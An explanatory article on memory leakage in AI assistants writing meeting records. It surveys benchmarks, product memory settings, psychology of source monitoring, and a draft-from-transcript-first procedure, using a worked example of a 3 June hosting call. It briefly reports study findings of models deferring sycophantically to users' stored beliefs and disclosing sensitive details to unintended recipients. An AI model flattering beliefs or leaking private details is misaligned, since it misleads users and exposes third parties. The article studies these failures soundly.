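Thematic bridging was the most common pattern, accounting for 50 of the 200 samples, but the study's failure rates were similar across patterns, ranging from about 45% to 53%. Having some connection between the memory and the question matters more. When the researchers replaced the memories in 50 samples with random ones from other samples, leakage rates, which had ranged from 4% to 59.5% across models, fell to between 2% and 20%.

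The 3 June call is connected to the memories by much more than a shared word or theme. Both use "budget" and "migration" in the same sense, about the same project. This makes it very tempting for the assistant to use the €40,000 from memory, but PersistBench would probably not count that as leakage, because it tests for memories from a different domain and both conversations are about work.

Some of the control tasks reward the same behaviour. The instructions for writing them call for questions where the model must "fill in the blanks" from memory, such as an invitation to a sister whose name is in a stored entry. Replacing "the budget" with "€40,000" also fills in a detail from memory, so a good score on PersistBench is weak evidence that a model would keep the figure out of the record.

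### Filters and prompts that reduce leakage

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by filtering memories before they reached the model. In the August follow-up, *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept all the memories in the prompt but grouped them under headings such as health, finance and schedule. A classifier model sorted the memories and could add new headings.

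| Remedy | Leakage | Failures where memory was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold raised from 0 to 60% (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% to 0% | 20% to 97% |
| Selection by a second model (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% to 31% | 19% to 27% |
| Similarity threshold of 50% (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% to 24.4% | 23.3% to 71.3% |
| Headings by subject (Hannoon and colleagues) | Down 8.8 points on average | 23.3% to 20.7% |

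At a threshold of 60%, the filter removed nearly all memories, including useful ones. The control tasks may exaggerate this loss, because the model that wrote them was instructed to use different words in the question and the memory (such as "canine" and "pooch"), which lowers similarity scores. Losing useful memories also matters less for an event record, since the transcript supplies nearly everything the writer needs. But the budget could be one of the few memories that pass even a high threshold.

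Using a second model to select memories gave a milder trade-off. When GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, decided which memories to retrieve for each question, leakage fell from 74% to 38% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 64% to 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the selector judged relevance to the question, and the May budget is relevant to the June call. A selector for event records would need a different rule, such as passing on spellings and layout preferences but no statements about the project. Storing different types of memory separately would make that rule easier to apply.

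Subject headings helped most when memories and questions clearly belonged to one domain. They would help little with the call, where the budget would appear under "finance" without showing that it came from another conversation. Headings that named the conversation and its date would be more useful, but nobody tested those.

Other researchers are looking for better criteria than similarity. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) uses a single statistical measure to decide whether to consult memory and which past turns to fetch. The method improved results most on tasks with long histories and unstated preferences, where similarity fails. *MemConflict* (2026) treats a memory as useful only if it is still valid, factually correct and applicable in context. The €40,000 figure would no longer be valid if the budget had dropped to €35,000. But an up-to-date figure could meet all three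 conditions and still not belong in the record of the call.

Instead of filtering memories, a developer can leave them in the prompt and change the instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several versions of the instructions on five models, with 50 samples from each category. The instructions in the *restrictive* prompt were to ignore all memories by default and use one only when "strictly necessary to answer correctly". The *optimised* prompt came from GEPA, an automatic method in which a model repeatedly revises a prompt after seeing example answers and the judge's reasons for their scores. The resulting instructions were to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant, and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

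The restrictive prompt reduced misuse but also reduced helpful personalisation. The optimised prompt gave a better balance. No other version had less leakage or less sycophancy without more failures where memory was needed. Much of its advantage came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other three models still deferred heavily to stored beliefs.

For the call of 3 June, though, the restrictive prompt is probably the better choice. The optimised prompt tells the model to use memories that are "directly relevant to answering the query", and a model could easily count the hosting budget among them. The restrictive prompt should keep the figure out, because the model can write a complete and correct record without it. That prompt still relies on the model's judgement, and a model might treat the memory as necessary on the grounds that readers need the sum.

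Hu and colleagues tested five methods that work between retrieval and answering, either by having the model reassess the retrieved memories or by condensing them. The methods that reduced over-personalisation the most raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but lowered scores for recalling facts from LoCoMo by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. Every combination scored well below the same model without memory.

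### Details that reach the wrong reader

A memory can also be relevant to the task but unsuitable for whoever will read the result. The €40,000 is an example if the supplier receives the record of the call. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied such disclosures by creating 10 fictional users, with about 147 personal details each, and having models write messages for them to people such as a landlord, a bank's loan officer or an employer's benefits coordinator.

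Each detail could be necessary for one message and inappropriate for another. GPT-5 labelled the details from the viewpoint of three personas with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels that all three agreed on. They then measured *completeness*, the share of necessary details that a message includes. They also measured the *violation* rate, the share of sensitive details that a model reveals at least once in a message where they don't belong, across five attempts at each message.

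Violation rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o included only 43.9% of the necessary details, against 57.6% for Qwen, so part of its lower violation rate came from sharing less information overall. Violations accumulate over tasks and attempts. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, with one attempt at each, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each. These rates measure leaks over long use, and the chance of a leak in any one message is much lower.

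Some of the disclosures had nothing to do with the message, as when a model told a university's financial aid office about a change in the user's blood pressure medication. More often, the models chose the right subject but included too much detail, which Mireshghallah and colleagues call a "granularity failure". GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 81.7% of the financial details it needed, but also 14.3% of those it should not have received. This resembles the hosting call more than most of PersistBench does, because the budget is relevant to the subject of the record and only the figure should be left out.

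Stricter privacy instructions reduced GPT-5's violations but also its completeness. Reasoning helped one Qwen model reduce violations with almost no loss of completeness. Training may help more. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a training method kept a small model's violation rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training.

### Memory settings in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Users can apply some of these limits themselves. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes two memory settings for a project. With *default memory*, chats in the project can use the user's saved memories and, on most plans, conversations outside the project. With *project-only memory*, they can't use either. Shared projects always have project-only memory.

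Neither setting separates one event from the rest of a project. If the team discussed the budget in its hosting project in May, ChatGPT can refer to that chat in June. It doesn't show a list of what it remembers from a project. To keep a conversation out, the user has to delete it or, where the settings allow, move it elsewhere. Users can also save ChatGPT's responses as project sources, so a record that mixes in memories could become reference material for the next record. A change of setting may take a few hours to take effect, so switching just before writing up a call may be too late.

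A temporary chat in ChatGPT may still draw on memory. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the user chooses between "Personalized", which can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, and "Unpersonalized", which uses none of them. OpenAI says that personalisation is on by default and that the user can't change the setting after sending the first message. Notebookcheck (2026) attributes its report of this choice to OpenAI's release notes of 27 and 28 August, so older advice to use a temporary chat to avoid memory may no longer be enough.

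If the user saves an unpersonalised chat, it becomes a regular one, and ChatGPT may use it to personalise later replies. To keep a record of the chat out of memory, the user can copy the text elsewhere and leave the chat unsaved.

Claude's equivalent is the incognito chat. Anthropic says that these chats don't use existing memory, that Claude leaves them out of future memories, and that later searches of past chats won't draw on them. For ordinary chats, Anthropic offers a separate switch for searching past conversations.

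Gemini users can turn "personal context" on or off, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Android Authority, citing Google's support page, reports that Gemini's temporary chats also lack personalised responses and connected apps.

In ChatGPT, a user can shut out old chats and still keep the right spellings and layout. The user creates a new project with project-only memory for the call, adds the transcript, and puts the names and layout in the project's instructions. The May budget then stays outside the project.

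## Telling sources apart while writing

A user can choose project settings that keep the May budget out of the record of 3 June. But many people never change the defaults, and some calls make little sense without background. In those cases, the assistant has the transcript and the memories in the same prompt and must keep them apart as it writes. Psychologists have studied how people tell sources apart since the 1970s, and in 2026 two research teams adapted their experiments to language models.

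### How people judge where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework that covers eyewitness testimony, other people's ideas that we take for our own, and fiction that we come to accept as fact. In this framework, memories have no labels that name their source, so people infer the source from what the memory is like. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the features they can use: details of time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of their own reasoning. Someone who remembers how a news story sounded, but no pictures, may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

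*Reality monitoring* is the part of this ability that separates what happened from what a person only imagined. On average, memories of real events have more sensory and contextual detail, and memories of imagined events have more traces of thinking. Individual memories don't always fit this pattern, so people sometimes confuse the two.

People also rely on plausibility. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, a reader decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This works when sources are predictable. According to *Children’s ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment*, errors become more likely when two sources are similar, an event happens repeatedly or a lot of time has passed. A colleague who wrote up the June call from memory in August would face all three conditions. Plausibility would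 also mislead them, because one would expect a hosting budget to come up on a call with a hosting supplier.

### Loftus's misinformation experiments

*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews half a century of research on how later information changes what people remember. In an experiment that Elizabeth Loftus published with John Palmer in 1974, people watched films of car accidents and then estimated the cars' speed. They gave higher estimates when the question used the words "smashed into" instead of "hit". A week later, the people who had read "smashed" were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none.

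Hundreds of later studies used the same basic design, in which people see an event, receive false information about it and then try to recall the event. Some participants remembered a yield sign where there had been a stop sign. This loss of accuracy is called the *misinformation effect*. Loftus and colleagues attribute it partly to source-monitoring errors, in which people fill a gap in their memory with the later information and mistake it for something they saw. The effect is stronger when people encounter the false detail several times, especially in different media.

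Warnings help, though not reliably. Older studies found that a warning before the false information worked much better than one afterwards. A later meta-analysis found that warnings given afterwards cut the false information's effect by nearly half, but the results ranged from no benefit to complete protection. Warnings about a specific detail worked better than general ones.

A blended record is itself post-event misinformation for the people who were on the call. If Priya reads "the team confirmed €40,000" a week later, she may come to remember hearing the figure, and this is more likely if she sees it again in an email and on a slide. So when someone who was on the call reads the draft and says it matches their memory, that is weak evidence that the draft is correct, and checking the transcript is safer.

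### Labels that a model can read

Like a person recalling an event, a model writing a record combines material from several places into one fluent account, and a plausible detail can end up in the wrong place. But unlike a witness, who can't replay the event, the model has the exact words of the transcript in its prompt the whole time it is writing. Developers can also give it source labels, which human memories lack. In *MemStrata* (2026), a memory system for answering questions, each stored passage has a session number, a turn number and its exact position in the original text, along with the date and speaker if the system knows them. Software checks that the quoted words match the original, and it records missing details as missing instead of guessing.

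A model can mix up sources even when they are labeled. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) tested 20 models on messages in which a user pastes a text to be edited and then types a comment that isn't part of it. When nothing marked the boundary, every model put material from the comment into some of its edited texts. Separating the two with a blank line made no significant difference. Explicit markers significantly reduced the problem in 19 of the 20 models but did not eliminate it.

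Seventeen of the models absorbed comments more often when the comments fitted the pasted text. The effect was strongest when the researchers replaced a casual sentence after some computer code with a code comment. The replacement also changed what the comment meant, so the experiment doesn't show which aspect of the fit mattered. The result is still a reason for concern about the call of 3 June, because "€40,000" fits naturally into a sentence about keeping to the budget.

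Small formatting choices can also matter. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that separating items with a line break instead of a space significantly changed how much attention a small Llama model gave to the item it had to look up.

More elaborate labels are not always better. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a bid-writing system in which the model works from a file of notes on how to position each bid. When the researchers converted these notes from prose to nested XML tags, the number of outputs that passed a check for answering the question fell from 23 to 15 out of 31, and the number that kept required wording intact fell from 19 to 13 out of 24. The researchers attribute this to the tags making the requesting organisation more prominent, so that the model put it first. They conclude that structure helps a model find things in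 reference material but can distort the emphasis when the model writes from that material. The samples are small enough that chance could account for part of the drop.

For an event record, this suggests labelling each turn of the transcript with its speaker and time, and clearly marking where any memories begin and end. Turning the memories into a detailed profile could be a mistake, because a tagged field for Priya's opinion of the supplier might give that opinion more weight in the record than it had on the call.

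### Models that lose track of their own words

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families a task from human reality-monitoring research. In each trial, a model either received a pair of words and had to copy the second, or received only the first word and had to make up the second. It then had to identify whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

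In the first experiment, the question came in the same reply or within the next few turns. In the second, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about their sources. In half of those sessions, it received feedback after each answer.

| When the model had to name the source | Correct for supplied words | Correct for the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | From about chance to 100%, depending on the model | 100% |
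| After a delay, without feedback | 76% | 38% |
| After a delay, with feedback | 57% | 57% |

Every model identified its own words perfectly when asked immediately, but after a delay and without feedback, the models did so only 38% of the time.

The 76% for supplied words looks like good recall, but much of it comes from a habit of answering "supplied". Without feedback, the models said this about 76% of the supplied words and also about 62% of their own. A standard measure of how well someone can tell two sources apart is

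d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of its own words that a model correctly calls its own, F is the share of supplied words that it wrongly calls its own, and z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means that the model can't tell them apart at all. The averages in the table give z(0.38) − z(0.24), or about 0.4. Most of the models scored close to 0 individually. Llama 3.3 70B was much better, at 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

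The delay was also less severe than it sounds, because the earlier turns stayed in the same conversation and a model could in principle look up who had written each word. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the context limit at the software's default, so some early pairs may have dropped out of longer sessions.

These are not frontier models, and naming the source of a word is a much simpler task than summarising a meeting. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model can tell a transcript from a stored memory, since both come from outside the model. It is more relevant to content the assistant infers. For example, the assistant might conclude that Omar will own the migration and write this in a draft. If someone later asks in the same chat where the statement came from, the assistant may say it came from the call.

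Asking the assistant how sure it is would not help much, because in the delayed test, a model's stated confidence did not predict whether it had named the right source.

Models are also poor at reporting what influenced an answer. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), one model, before any special training, acknowledged notes in its system prompt in only 29% of the cases where they had changed its answer. Products often put memories in the system prompt, so asking a model "did you use anything from memory?" is a poor way to check a record.

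### A misinformation test for memory systems

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, adapted Loftus's design to test the memory systems behind AI assistants. Their test suite, MEMPROBE, has 56 episodes, of which 14 are about misinformation. Each episode establishes a fact, such as a project's owner or a deadline, adds unrelated conversations and then introduces a competing value. The system should accept the new value if it comes from a reliable source, such as a correction by the user, but keep the original if the new value comes from a rumour, an out-of-date tool reading or an assistant's hallucination. Four questions per episode test what the system now treats as true and whether it still has the history behind it.

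Six memory systems processed the conversations one at a time, and Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions using what each system had stored. For comparison, Gemini also answered them from the full conversations. The last column of the table covers all 56 episodes and combines questions about who introduced a value with questions about the status of a competing value.

| What Gemini had to work with | Misinformation episodes | Source and status questions |
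|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | 91.1% | 66.1% |
| A-MEM | 85.7% | 64.5% |
| Cognee | 80.4% | 64.5% |
| LangMem | 66.1% | 46.8% |
| Graphiti | 60.7% | 41.9% |
| MemoryOS | 55.4% | 33.9% |
| Mem0 | 46.4% | 17.7% |

The differences between systems mostly arose in storage. Ding and Wu inspected the source errors by hand and found that the memory no longer contained the source in 20 of Mem0's 27 errors, compared with only 2 of A-MEM's 8. Every system had a similar number of errors, between 6 and 9, in which the source was available but Gemini missed it.

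A writer with the whole transcript can still give the wrong source in a record. When Ding and Wu compared three models with the full conversations, GPT-5.4 gave the current value correctly 96.4% of the time but named the value's source correctly only 76.5% of the time. For the weaker Qwen3-32B, the figures were 94.6% and 41.2%. In another of their checks, however, a model with the full conversations answered 97.1% of the source questions correctly, so the size of the gap probably depends a good deal on the scoring.

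Systems that did well on the misinformation episodes also did well on the other three types, with correlations of at least 0.85, so the misinformation scores don't measure a separate skill. A-MEM again ranked first overall and Mem0 last on a second suite of 40 episodes with new facts.

MEMPROBE also rewards a system for accepting a reliable correction, because its questions are about what is true now. The record of 3 June, however, has to leave out even a corrected budget figure.

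### Writing from the event first

A model can't confuse the call with a memory that isn't in its prompt, so the procedure below has the assistant finish the record before it consults any memories. Researchers have tested versions of some steps, but none of the studies described here tested the whole procedure on event records.

1. **Write from the event evidence alone.** The assistant gets the transcript, the slides and any notes from the call, in a chat without memory. Its instructions are to keep vague remarks vague.
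2. **Check each claim against the transcript.** For every claim, the checker finds the passage that supports it and compares the speaker, the wording and whether the remark was a suggestion, a question or a decision. It corrects or deletes any claim that the transcript doesn't support. It then lists the references that the call leaves unexplained.
3. **Consult memory only for the listed gaps.** The assistant searches for each item on the list and nothing else.
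4. **Add what memory supplies as separate, labelled notes.** The text of the record stays as it was.

If E is the event evidence and M is the memory, the steps are

draft = write(E)

record = check(draft, E)

notes = look up(gaps in record, M)

and the reader receives the record followed by the notes. M appears only in the last line, so changing the memories can change the notes but not the record.

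The second step is necessary because a draft can misreport its sources even without memories. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined models' answers to questions about documents and found that the typical error was an interpretation the documents didn't support, rather than an invented fact or number. Models also dropped attributions, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. In the same way, an assistant with no memories can turn "Priya said" into "the team agreed".

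### Checking for support, not just contradiction

A check is only useful if it brings in something new. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that the value of revision in general depends on what the second pass "knows that the first did not". Chain-of-Verification, one of the methods it covers, has a model answer questions about its draft separately, so that the draft's wording has less influence on the answers, but the model still draws on the same knowledge. For an event record, the checker should go back to the transcript each time.

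The fact-checking prompt in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), which describes a system for summarising meetings, has a model compare one fact at a time with the source text and flag unsupported assumptions, inferences and exaggerations. The model applies the same test to the background information stored with each fact, which is a likely place for remembered content to enter.

Some correction methods apply a looser test. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system that tries to correct a summary S while changing as little as possible. Its goal is to find the version S′ that minimises

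α·NED(S′, S) − β·Sem(S′, S) + γ·H(S′ | D, ℰ)

where NED measures how much the wording has changed, Sem measures how close the meaning still is, and H measures how far the new version contradicts the source document D and a pool of evidence ℰ. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between them. In practice, the system extracts up to ten claims and rewrites a claim only when the evidence against it passes a threshold.

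That is reasonable for news, where a light edit preserves a mostly accurate summary. But it would leave "the team confirmed a budget of €40,000" in place, because nothing on the call contradicts the figure. A checker for event records has to remove claims that lack support, even if nothing contradicts them, and it should accept support only from the event. It also can't stop at ten claims, since an hour-long call could easily produce more.

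### The procedure on the 3 June call

The table shows the two open questions from the call at each step of the procedure. The first draft contains two mistakes that a model could make without any memories.

| Step | Budget | Migration |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | The team agreed to keep to the budget | Lena will find an owner for the migration |
| After the check | Priya said the team would keep to the budget | Lena said someone needed to own the migration; nobody took it on |
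| Gap | Which sum "the budget" means | None |
| Found in memory | On 12 May, the user said Finance had pencilled in €40,000 | No search |
| Note | The figure, with its date and origin | None |

The migration has no gap because Lena was raising a question, which the call left open, rather than referring to a particular person. The memory that Omar ran the last migration doesn't answer that question, so the assistant has no reason to check memory. But "the budget" refers to a sum that exists outside the call, and memory may supply it.

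Priya's distrust of the supplier never comes up, since no item on the list leads to it. It can't affect the record's emphasis either, because the assistant has already finished writing the record. If the team sends the record to the supplier, they can leave the notes out.

### Names, acronyms and references

An assistant that writes without memory is more likely to make some mistakes. If transcription software turns "Omar" into "Homer", an assistant that knows nothing about the team might keep the error. It might also misread "DR", which on a hosting call could mean disaster recovery or data residency.

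A short glossary solves much of this problem. It can list the names of the people on the call, the correct spelling of products and the usual meaning of the team's acronyms. The writer may use it to work out which words someone said, but not to add to them, so they may correct "Homer" to "Omar" but not replace "the budget" with "€40,000". The entries have to be minimal, because one that reads "Omar, who ran the last migration" would again mix memory with the record. If an acronym has two possible meanings, the writer should leave it as it is and add it to the list of gaps.

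References to earlier events are harder. Suppose Omar had said "let's do it the way we did in March." A writer without memory might take this as a remark about timing, when Omar meant a method the team had used before. The writer wouldn't list the remark as a gap, because it wouldn't know it had misunderstood.

One remedy is to have a person or model with access to memory read the finished record and raise questions without editing it. If this reviewer asks, "Could this refer to the method from March?", the writer checks the transcript and can correct the sentence if the transcript supports that reading. If the transcript allows either reading, the record should quote Omar's words and leave the explanation to a note.

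This won't catch every misreading, and the memory-free draft may need a lot of correction if the call was highly technical. I still expect it to be the safer starting point for most calls, because a reader can see that "the budget" is vague and ask what it means, but has no reason to question a precise figure.

### When a second pass puts the figure back

Later editing can undo the first two steps. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) includes a prompt for revising a summary in response to a reviewer's feedback. The prompt forbids the model from adding facts that are in neither the draft nor the feedback. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on what the reviewer has read. One of the prompt's examples of feedback is "Incorporate more specific figures". A reviewer with access to the May chat could make that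 request and supply the budget figure, and the model would add €40,000 to the record without breaking the rule. Anyone who can request changes to the text should therefore work from the event evidence alone, or only ask questions.

Combining the record with the notes also carries a risk. A model given both and asked to polish the document may move the figure from the note into the sentence about the budget, much as the models in the editing test absorbed comments into pasted text. Ordinary software can append the notes without rewriting anything. If a model edits the record afterwards, the claims need to be checked again.

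A strict check can also remove too much. If the checker deleted Lena's remark about the migration, every remaining sentence would be accurate, but the record would no longer show that the job had no owner. The survey of hallucination methods recommends measuring both how many claims gained support in a revision and how much of the original's supported content survived. For a call record, this means comparing the checked version with the first draft and restoring any supported remark that is missing.

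Corrections should also be specific. In the word-pair experiment, feedback that mostly told the models whether they were right or wrong multiplied the odds of miscopying a supplied word by 3.7. The tasks were small and the models older, but the result is a reason not to keep telling an assistant "that's wrong" in the same long chat. A new request that includes the faulty sentence and the relevant passage from the transcript gives the model the information needed to fix the error.

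## Marking remembered and inferred content

Event-first drafting gives the user a record of the call and, separately, a few notes from memory. The assistant still has to decide which statements belong in the record and which in the notes, and how to make the difference clear to someone who will never open the transcript.

### Four kinds of statement

| Kind of statement | Example | Where it belongs |
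|---|---|---|
| Said at the event | Priya said the team would keep to the budget | In the record, with the speaker's name |
| Inferred from the event | Nobody took on the migration | In the record if the transcript settles it; otherwise marked as an inference or left out |
| Remembered from elsewhere | Finance had pencilled in €40,000 | Outside the record, in a note with its origin and date |
| General knowledge | Moving to new servers often causes downtime | Outside the record, and usually not needed at all |

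Inferences need the most judgement, because no useful record can do without them. No single line of the transcript shows that nobody took on the migration during the call, but the whole transcript does. One test is whether an inference could be false even if the transcript is complete and accurate. This one could not, but "the team is worried about the migration" could, since Lena may just have been working through a list. If readers need an inference that could be false in this way, the record should mark it as the writer's own reading. In clinical notes, where an inference may amount to a diagnosis, people disagree about how far the writer may go.

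Some statements, such as "Omar will own the migration", mix inference with memory. Marking this one as an inference would suggest that it came from the call alone. Leaving a statement out of the record is safer if it depends on information from outside the event.

General knowledge can help an assistant interpret the transcript. If Omar had said "I'll send it tomorrow", the record could give the date as 4 June, because the date of the call allows only one reading. But if nobody raised the supplier's duties under data protection law, a sentence about them would mislead readers into thinking the team had discussed them, even if it described the law accurately.

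### What Priya meant by "the budget"

The sentence "Priya said the team would keep to the €40,000 budget" looks like a faithful report with one helpful detail. It actually combines three claims:

1. Priya said the team would keep to the budget. The transcript supports this.
2. By 12 May, Finance had pencilled in €40,000 for hosting. The memory entry supports this.
3. The budget Priya meant was that €40,000. Neither source establishes this.

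The third claim is easy to miss. Priya may have known about a cut to €35,000, or may have meant the budget for the whole project, including staff time. A mark such as "€40,000 (from a chat in May)" shows where the figure came from but not that Priya's meaning is uncertain.

Even if Priya did mean €40,000, the figure doesn't belong in a report of her words. Philosophers of language have long discussed how swapping one description for another can make a true report of speech false. Someone who says they admire the author of an anonymous novel hasn't said that they admire their neighbour, even if the neighbour wrote it.

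A complete note would therefore read: "Priya gave no figure. On 12 May, the user said Finance had pencilled in €40,000 for hosting. Nobody has confirmed that Priya meant this sum."

A practical test for smaller uses of memory, such as correcting a name, is whether the speaker could fairly object, "I never said that." Priya could fairly say this about the figure, but Omar couldn't about the correct spelling of his name.

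Other small additions can mislead. If the company employs two people called Omar, adding a surname identifies one of them as the person on the call, so the surname should come from the list of participants. A remembered job title may be out of date, and "Lena, head of infrastructure" makes her remark seem more authoritative than it does in the transcript.

### Five ways to mark what the call left open

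The blended record reads, "The team confirmed €40,000. Omar will own the migration." The table shows five rewrites of it, with invented line numbers.

| Form | Rewritten record | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Citation to the transcript | Priya said the team would keep to the budget (line 112). Lena said someone needed to own the migration (line 140); nobody took it on. | 25 |
| Inline wording | Priya said the team would keep to the budget (no figure stated on the call; €40,000 pencilled in by Finance, from a chat on 12 May). Lena said someone needed to own the migration; nobody took it on. | 38 |
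| Separate context section | Priya said the team would keep to the budget. Lena said someone needed to own the migration; nobody took it on. *Background, not from the call:* In a chat on 12 May, the user said Finance had pencilled in €40,000 for hosting. | 42 |
| Visible gap | Priya said the team would keep to the budget (figure not stated). Lena said someone needed to own the migration (owner: none named). | 23 |
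| Question to the user | Priya said the team would keep to the budget. Lena said someone needed to own the migration; nobody took it on. *To the user:* Which sum did Priya mean by "the budget"? | 32 |

*Citations* make checking quick, but they don't show that a figure is missing. They also work badly for things that didn't happen, since there is no single line to cite for "nobody took it on". If someone pastes a cited sentence into an email without the transcript, the recipient can't look up "line 112", although the sentence is still true.

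*Inline wording* is the clearest form for a reader who sees only that sentence. But ten such brackets would make a record tiring to read, and a colleague might shorten one to "(€40,000)", which mixes the sources again. Memory software could also shorten the brackets when it saves the record, because extraction tends to drop qualifications.

A *separate context section* keeps the record easy to read, and the team can remove the section before sending the record to the supplier. Each note should include its origin and date, because a heading such as "Background" may be lost when someone copies the notes.

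A *visible gap* takes almost no effort to leave and discloses nothing. It also helps in July, when the assistant looks up the June record and finds that the call produced no figure. But readers who need the sum have to look for it elsewhere.

A *question to the user* can resolve the uncertainty before the record is sent. This works only if the user knows the answer, and people who get twenty questions after every call will soon stop reading them. The question should be open, because "Did Priya mean €40,000?" suggests an answer and may affect what the user remembers. The reply comes after the call, so the assistant should add it to the record with a date: "On 4 June, Priya confirmed that she had meant €35,000."

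In all five rewrites, the sentence about the call is still true if the mark disappears. That isn't so for "The team confirmed €40,000*", with a footnote explaining that the figure comes from memory. Coloured text, icons and notes that appear under the cursor have the same weakness, since they often disappear when someone copies the text. A mark should only add information to a sentence that is already true.

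For most calls, leaving a visible gap where a detail is missing is probably enough, and the assistant can add a context section if the user wants the background. It is worth interrupting the user to ask about the missing detail when someone will act on it, for instance by paying an invoice.

### What wrong summaries do to memory

The misinformation experiments suggest that a false record can mislead even the people who were on the call. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested this with AI-generated summaries.

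According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), participants watched a 25-second animation of a car approaching a junction and hitting a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that mentioned either the right sign or the wrong one, then took a 12-question test with two choices per question. Of the 331 people who finished, 328 passed the attention checks.

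Participants who read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one. They had not forgotten the animation in general, since 96.6% remembered whether it took place by day or at night.

The gap combines the harm done by the misleading summary with the help given by the accurate one, which reminded people of the right answer. The researchers introduced the errors deliberately, by editing AI-written summaries to contain the wrong sign. The experiment is therefore fairly close to the case of a blended record, in which one plausible detail is wrong and the text around it is accurate. But a budget figure that nobody mentioned would add a detail instead of replacing one, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

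In a separate part of the study, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 summaries of the animations, and 19 left out the collision. This shows that a fluent summary can miss the main event. However, two short clips and one prompt aren't enough to establish a general error rate, and summarising video is a different task from summarising a transcript.

According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), participants accepted the false detail in the summary equally often whether they were told an AI or a person had written it, and regardless of how much they trusted AI.

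Active checking seems to work better. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired memory and changed how people viewed the incident. Two safeguards, actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage, largely reduced these effects. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), more cautiously describes the protection as partial.

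For the 3 June call, this suggests asking Priya, Omar and Lena to check the record against the transcript for mistakes, instead of just asking whether it "looks right".

### Forgetting what the assistant contributed

Users also lose track of what they wrote themselves. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of ideas for solving problems and then write a sentence about each idea, doing each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they saw 40 of their own sentences among 20 unfamiliar ones and had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

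People correctly named the source of an idea 92.4% of the time when they had come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves, but only 37.7% of the time when the idea had come from the chatbot and they had written the sentence.

A call record is closer to the opposite arrangement, where people supply the ideas and the AI writes the sentences. In that arrangement, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 86% lower than for people working alone. Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

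The task was to distinguish one's own work from a chatbot's, not the content of a call from that of an older chat. Still, the result is a good reason to mark sources while writing the record. A user who sees the €40,000 in an unmarked summary a week later may be unable to tell whether it came from the call, their own edits or the assistant.

### Whether readers notice labels

Many AI products carry a general warning that the output may contain mistakes. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested such a disclaimer on a misleading AI-written article. According to Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?*, the disclaimer had no effect, and the article influenced people's reasoning whether or not they knew an AI had written it.

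A larger review found some benefit from warning people in advance. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes it as a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) of 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. Brief explanations and reminders given before people saw misinformation lowered its perceived credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, according to Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods*. If the ratings follow a normal curve, an average reader who was warned would rate the misinformation about as credible as someone between the 33rd and 43rd percentiles of unwarned readers. The article calls labels on AI content "trickier".

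These findings are easier to reconcile if credibility and influence are separate. A reader can rate a text as less believable and still reason from its content.

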